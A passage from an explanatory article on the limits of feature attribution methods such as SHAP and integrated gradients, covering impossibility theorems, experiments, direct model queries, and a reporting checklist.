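If the slope at the input is steeper than $\beta d/2$, the attribution must therefore have the right sign, after accounting for which side of the input the baseline is on. The bound loosens with the square of the distance, so a distant baseline such as a black image makes this condition much harder to meet.

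Taimeskhanov and Garreau prove a similar result for many features. Any method that satisfies completeness, linearity and sensitivity (b) attributes to each feature its gradient times its distance from the baseline, plus a remainder that shrinks to zero as the model approaches a linear one. Their bound on the remainder requires that a small change in a model's outputs cause only a small change in its attributions. Integrated gradients can violate this condition when there are several features, because a small, rapid fluctuation in the outputs can have steep gradients. Its remainder is still small for smooth models because their curvature is limited.

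*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* describes sums of one-feature functions as, in a sense, the prime example of models that SHAP explains successfully, because SHAP recovers exactly what each function contributes at the input, relative to that function's average. The counterexamples in the impossibility proof all belong to this class. SHAP divides the credit correctly for every one of them, but the resulting attributions give no information about the slope.

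The same study proves that SHAP is uninformative, under the study's definition, for decision trees of unlimited depth, and even for sums of such trees that each use only one feature. (A decision tree makes a prediction through a series of yes-or-no questions about the features, and its depth is the maximum number of questions in a row.) SHAP becomes informative when the depth is limited. For trees of unlimited depth, it remains uninformative even with explanations for any finite number of random inputs.

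### Other methods and other questions

A method can also fall outside the theorem by lacking completeness or linearity. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) describes a method that learns scores for parts of a language model by using them to select which parts to keep. The selection depends only on the differences between scores. Adding 1 to every score therefore changes their sum but not the selection, so the sum can't be tied to the model's output, and completeness fails. Linearity also fails, because when the method runs on a single part, it has no other part to compare it with, and the score stays at its starting value of 0. Linearity would then require every part of a larger additive model to get 0 as well.

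The fact that the theorem doesn't cover a method doesn't show that the method can be used to answer questions about recourse. A method that assigned zero to every feature would be useless, but the theorem wouldn't cover it either, because it would be incomplete.

Complete and linear attributions can still be informative under the theorem. They give the exact total change from the baseline, and their rankings can predict the effects of larger changes. In a test reported in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (Nguyen, 2026), deleting parts of the text in the order ranked by integrated gradients beat deleting them in random order for 91% of the targets. The study also found that the attributions often failed to sum to the total change on a language model that switches between sub-networks, because the choice of sub-network changed along the line from the baseline.

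The 91% is consistent with the theorem. The theorem is about small steps around the input, whereas deleting a word moves the input a long way, often towards something like the baseline. The 91% is also a success rate over many targets, so a few complete failures hardly affect it, while a single one would reduce a worst-case rate to zero.

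## Attributions compared with direct queries to the model

The 2024 theorem covers the worst case, so it doesn't show how often attributions mislead users of networks trained in practice. Bilodeau and colleagues measured this and also worked out how much a user can learn by changing a feature and running the model again.

### Experiments on trained networks

The experiments used five tabular and three image datasets, with ten networks trained on each dataset and 20 examples taken per network, for a total of 200 per dataset. Each example was tested on the two questions from the corollaries: whether raising a feature would raise the output (recourse), and whether the output depends on the feature near this input (spurious features). Anyone who can run the network can check the answers by changing the feature.

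An attribution is a number, but both questions need a yes or a no, so the user has to pick a threshold and answer "yes" above it. A bad threshold could make a good method look useless. A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve avoids this by plotting the true positive rate against the false positive rate for every threshold. Random guessing gives the diagonal, where the two rates are equal. A perfect method reaches the top left corner, where it finds every true case with no false positives.

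The four one-feature models A to D can serve as a small test set. Raising the feature raises the output in A and D but not in B or C. Integrated gradients gives attributions of 1, 1, 1 and 0, so a threshold of 0.5 gives a "yes" for A, B and C. That is a true positive rate of 50% and a false alarm rate of 100%, which is below the diagonal. The gradients are 1, −1, 0 and 5, and the same threshold gives a "yes" only for A and D.

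On the real datasets, SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every case. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but on images every method was close to guessing.

The results on tabular data are more telling. SHAP and integrated gradients did badly there, and a single contrived model can't account for this as it can in the theorem, because ROC curves count successes over many examples. Most of the better methods use the network's behavior close to the input. They succeeded only sometimes, which also fits the theory, since the distance over which a gradient is reliable differs from model to model.

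The image results are harder to interpret because the features were single pixels. One pixel usually has very little effect on a classifier, and people rarely want recourse for one. They ask about regions such as a watermark or a lesion, which cover hundreds of pixels, and summing attributions over a region may or may not work better. The networks were also small, so the experiments don't establish how the methods would perform on large modern networks.

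### The number of queries

The alternative is to ask the model directly. Suppose a user wants to know whether any value of one feature within a certain range would change the output by at least $\varepsilon$. The user draws $n$ values at random from the range, runs the model on each while leaving the other features alone, and answers "yes" if any output differs from the original one. If the feature has no effect in this range, no run will show a difference, so the true negative rate is 1. Bilodeau and colleagues give the true positive rate as

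$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n$$

Here $L$ is a limit on the model's steepness, so the output changes by at most $L$ when the feature moves by one unit. The formula is easiest to follow if $\delta$ is the full width of the range, rather than half of it as in the impossibility theorem.

Random queries work because of the steepness limit. If the output has changed by $\varepsilon$ at some value, it can't return to its original level within $\varepsilon/L$ of that value. A query anywhere in this stretch of width $2\varepsilon/L$ would reveal a change, and a random query lands there with probability $2\varepsilon/(L\delta)$.

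With $L = 1$, $\delta = 0.05$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the stretch is 0.02 wide and fills 40% of the range. All five queries miss it with probability $0.6^5$, or about 8%, so the true positive rate is 92%. The two rates then add to 1.92, whereas the theorem caps their sum at 1 for any complete and linear attribution. Five queries also take less computation than a typical integrated gradients calculation.

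The proof assumes that the largest change is not at the edge of the range. If a model's output stays flat and rises only over the last 0.01, the interval where a query would reveal the change is half as wide, and five random queries detect it only 67% of the time. Evenly spaced queries avoid this problem. With three queries, at one sixth, one half and five sixths of the range, every value is less than 0.01 from a query, so the queries always detect a change of 0.01.

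A more serious difficulty is that users rarely know $L$. If $L$ is 10 instead of 1, a random query succeeds only 4% of the time, and reaching a true positive rate of 90% takes 57 queries.

The number of queries needed also grows exponentially with the number of features that may change together. For ten features with the same numbers, where $L$ now limits how much the output changes when all of them move by up to one unit, a random query succeeds with probability $0.4^{10}$, or about one in 10,000. Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that about 20,000 queries are needed. By their formula, 20,000 queries give a true positive rate of 88%, and reaching 90% takes about 22,000. Twenty features would require about 200 million queries.

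Bilodeau and colleagues show that their number of queries is close to the minimum, so choosing the queries more cleverly doesn't help much. A grid with three values per feature covers every such change to the ten features, but it has $3^{10} = 59{,}049$ points. Any smaller set leaves a gap wide enough for a narrow peak to go undetected.

Direct queries suit narrow questions. A loan applicant who can change ten entries, one at a time, needs about 50 runs of the model. An applicant who wants to know whether any combination of small changes would help needs a search method or some knowledge of the model's structure.

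### What a query leaves open

A query gives the model's output at one input, and concluding anything about other inputs requires an assumption about the model. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* proves this for counterfactual explanations, which are queries that produced a different decision. If the model could be any continuous function, or a decision tree of any depth, a counterfactual gives no information about other inputs, because the decision might change back an arbitrarily short distance away.

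A counterfactual also shows how the model treats nearby inputs if we know the model's score there and the limit $L$ on how steeply the score can change. For example, if the decision flips at a score of 0, the counterfactual scores 0.3 and $L$ is 1, every input less than 0.3 away from the counterfactual gets the same decision as the counterfactual. If the counterfactual is instead guaranteed to be the nearest one to the original input, every closer input must get the original decision. Practical programs can't guarantee this because they search by trial and error.

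Rules have a similar weakness. The anchors method returns a rule such as "income above 50,000 and no missed payments", along with the share of inputs satisfying it that get the same decision. The rule is informative for trees of any depth if that share is 100%, but not if it is 99%, because the exceptions could be anywhere among the inputs that satisfy the rule.

Queries also concern the model, not the world. *On Measuring Intrinsic Causal Attributions in Deep Neural Networks* (Saha, Rathore and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a network that predicts how long patients take to recover. Sicker patients get more aggressive treatment, so the network may link that treatment with slow recovery. If switching the treatment in the network's input gives a faster predicted recovery, the result is correct about the network, but it is no reason to switch the patient's treatment. Saha and colleagues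 propose attributions that separate a feature's own contribution from what it passes on from its causes. Their method requires knowing which features influence which, and it assumes that no hidden factor influences several of them.

### Objections to the theorems

Critics can reply that training may never produce the bad models in the proofs. The average-case result and the experiments partly answer this objection, although the first uses random polynomials and the second small networks. *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (2024) addresses the same objection to earlier counterexamples to SHAP, which treated class labels as numbers and might have come from a small pool of unusual classifiers. It concludes that the failures are widespread, even among models with limited steepness.

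*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, however, counts an explanation as informative only if it rules out some behaviour with certainty. A user might be satisfied with high probability, and might already know a lot about how trained networks usually behave. The study leaves that case to future research. For now, the best evidence on typical networks comes from experiments, whose results are discouraging for integrated gradients and SHAP and mixed for the gradient.

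Many users never ask a local question, so the theorem is no objection to what they do. Examples are a customer who wants the parts of a premium to add up, and a chemist who uses a strange map as a hint and then tests it by altering the molecule. The Mindful Modeler newsletter post *Should we stop interpreting ML models because XAI methods are imperfect?* calls the demand for flawless methods "explainability perfectionism". It accepts the criticisms as a guide for research but defends using imperfect methods in practice.

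*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* accepts such explanations for exploring data and debugging code, where a wrong hint does little harm, but not for legal or safety-critical uses. A doctor who sees a large SHAP value for blood pressure will be tempted to predict what happens if the pressure comes down, but the SHAP value doesn't support that prediction. The proofs assume exact values and good intentions, so the problem can arise even when the provider is honest and the calculation is correct. A better display can't supply information that the values lack.

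The most interesting objection is that users could choose a baseline that fits their question. For the lender's models A and B, a baseline of 1.1 instead of 0 gives an attribution of −0.1 under A and 0.1 under B, so the applicant can tell which direction to change the feature. This is consistent with the theorem because the new baseline lies inside the neighbourhood. But by completeness, when only one feature differs from the baseline, its attribution equals the difference between the model's outputs at the input and at the baseline, so the user could get the same answer by querying the model at those two points, without computing an integral.

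An attribution can add to what direct queries provide when several features change at once. Suppose the model is $x_1x_2$ and an applicant at (1, 3) plans to move to (2, 4), which raises the score from 3 to 8. With (1, 3) as the baseline and (2, 4) as the input, integrated gradients assigns 3.5 of the 5 points to $x_1$ and 1.5 to $x_2$. Queries show that changing $x_1$ alone would add 3 points, changing $x_2$ alone would add 1, and the remaining point requires changing both. The queries are more informative here because the attributions hide the interaction by splitting its point between the two features. But nobody can query every combination of 200 features, so attributions that sum to the total change become more attractive.

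### Guarantees that do hold

Some later work has looked for inferences that attributions do support. One concerns a common practice in science, where researchers average the absolute SHAP values of each feature over a whole dataset and drop the features with small averages. Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025), in *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*, show that this can fail completely. Their counterexample has data on a ring, but a smaller one also works. Let the model be

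$$f(x_1, x_2) = x_1(4x_2 - 3)$$

and let half the rows of the data be (0, 0), a quarter (1, 1) and a quarter (−1, 1). Whenever $x_2 = 1$, the output is simply $x_1$, so the model plainly needs $x_1$ to tell the last two kinds of row apart.

The common version of SHAP replaces a missing feature with values from its own column, regardless of the other features. At (1, 1), revealing $x_1$ first combines $x_1 = 1$ with $x_2$ values of 0 and 1, which gives outputs of −3 and 1. Their average is −1, and the average output over the data is 0, so $x_1$ gets −1. If $x_2$ comes first, the expected output is 0 and revealing $x_1$ raises it to 1, so $x_1$ gets 1. The attribution to $x_1$ is the average of −1 and 1, which is 0. It is also 0 in every other row, so a researcher relying on these attributions would drop $x_1$.

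The trick depends on the output of −3 at (1, 0), a combination that never occurs in the data. Sarpong and Commey describe attacks that also exploit inputs outside the data, using models that discriminate on real people's data but not on the artificial inputs that SHAP and LIME create.

The remedy is to shuffle each column of the data separately before computing the SHAP values. The shuffled data contain rows such as (1, 0), where $x_1$ gets a SHAP value of −2, so its average is no longer zero. Bhattacharjee and colleagues prove that if a feature's SHAP value is zero for every row that shuffling could produce, the model doesn't use the feature on any of those rows. The proof relies on a SHAP value being the difference between two averages, one with the feature revealed and one without. The second average doesn't depend on the feature, so if the two are always equal, the first doesn't either.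 One can recover the model from the first average without using the feature, so the model doesn't depend on it.

A small average gives a weaker guarantee. If the model has $d$ features and outputs between 0 and 1, and the feature's average absolute SHAP value on shuffled data is at most $a$, then some function that ignores the feature matches the model with a mean squared error below $d^2a$. With ten features and an average of 0.001, the bound is 0.1, which allows a typical error of about 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the guarantee isn't very useful unless the average is tiny. The bound holds only for the shuffled rows, and the error could be larger on the real ones.

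A similar bound, with an extra term for sampling error, holds for KernelSHAP, the most popular program for estimating SHAP values. This doesn't contradict the 2024 theorem, because the researcher sees attributions for many inputs and asks about the model as a whole. Bhattacharjee and colleagues offer the shuffle to people who already use SHAP to drop features, but they don't recommend SHAP as the first choice for this.

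Other guarantees come from restricting the model, for example by limiting how fast its gradient can change or how deep its decision trees can be. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* therefore recommends that whoever provides an explanation also report how simple or stable the model is. It connects this with image classifiers, whose gradients tend to look noisy after ordinary training but are often readable after training that makes the network robust. Informativeness is still only a minimum requirement, because an explanation can rule out some of the model's possible behaviour without answering the user's question.

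*The Attribution Impossibility* proposes a partial workaround for its theorem about correlated features. Averaging the attributions over $M$ retrained models reduces their variance in proportion to $1/M$, which stabilizes the ranking. However, features in a correlated group then receive equal attributions, so the ranking no longer shows which of them matters more.

Taimeskhanov and Garreau go further and drop every axiom except linearity, because they regard completeness and sensitivity as too restrictive. They start with indicator functions, each of which is 1 inside a region and 0 outside it. Sums of these functions can approximate any continuous model on a bounded set of inputs, so a rule for explaining one of them extends to the whole model by addition. People can then debate the simpler question of how to explain a single region.

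### A checklist for reporting attributions

Sarpong and Commey think many failures come from unstated choices. In their taxonomy, an attribution depends on up to five things: what the model's output is taken to be when only some features are known, the baseline, the path, the distribution of altered inputs, and the rule for passing credit back through the layers.

They propose that studies report ten items. The right-hand column shows how they fill in the list for integrated gradients on an image classifier.

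| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Model and output | ResNet-50, raw score of the predicted class |
| Features and display | Single pixels |
| Baseline | The photograph with a blur 30 pixels wide |
| Meaning of a missing feature | It takes its baseline value |
| Path and sampling | Straight line, 200 steps |
| Axioms satisfied | Completeness, linearity, both sensitivity axioms, symmetry, implementation invariance |
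| Approximation error | Below 1%, compared with 2,000 steps |
| Randomization test | Passed |
| Faithfulness and stability | Insertion score of 0.74; maximum sensitivity to small input changes of 0.18 |
| Known weaknesses | Saturation, unrealistic images along the path |

The list would have prevented some of the disputes about integrated gradients. Even this example omits whether the map shows signed or absolute values, a choice that largely determined whether integrated gradients seemed to pass the randomization test in 2018.

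The same details help when two methods disagree. Sarpong and Commey advise first checking that both methods explain the same output and use the same features, then comparing their baselines and treatment of missing features, and finally measuring each method's numerical error. The disagreement is about the methods themselves only if all of these match. A plain gradient and a SHAP value measure different things, so one would not expect them to agree.

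The checklist is a proposal, not an agreed standard, and it has no line for the conclusion the reader is supposed to draw, which the impossibility theorem makes necessary. A lender could fill in all ten lines for models A and B, and the reports would still give both the same attribution. Sarpong and Commey quote and reject a claim they found in published papers, that raising a feature by one unit would change the prediction by the size of its attribution, but a study could make that claim and still complete the checklist. An eleventh line could state the intended conclusion and, if it concerns what the model would do with a different input, the result of running the model on that input.
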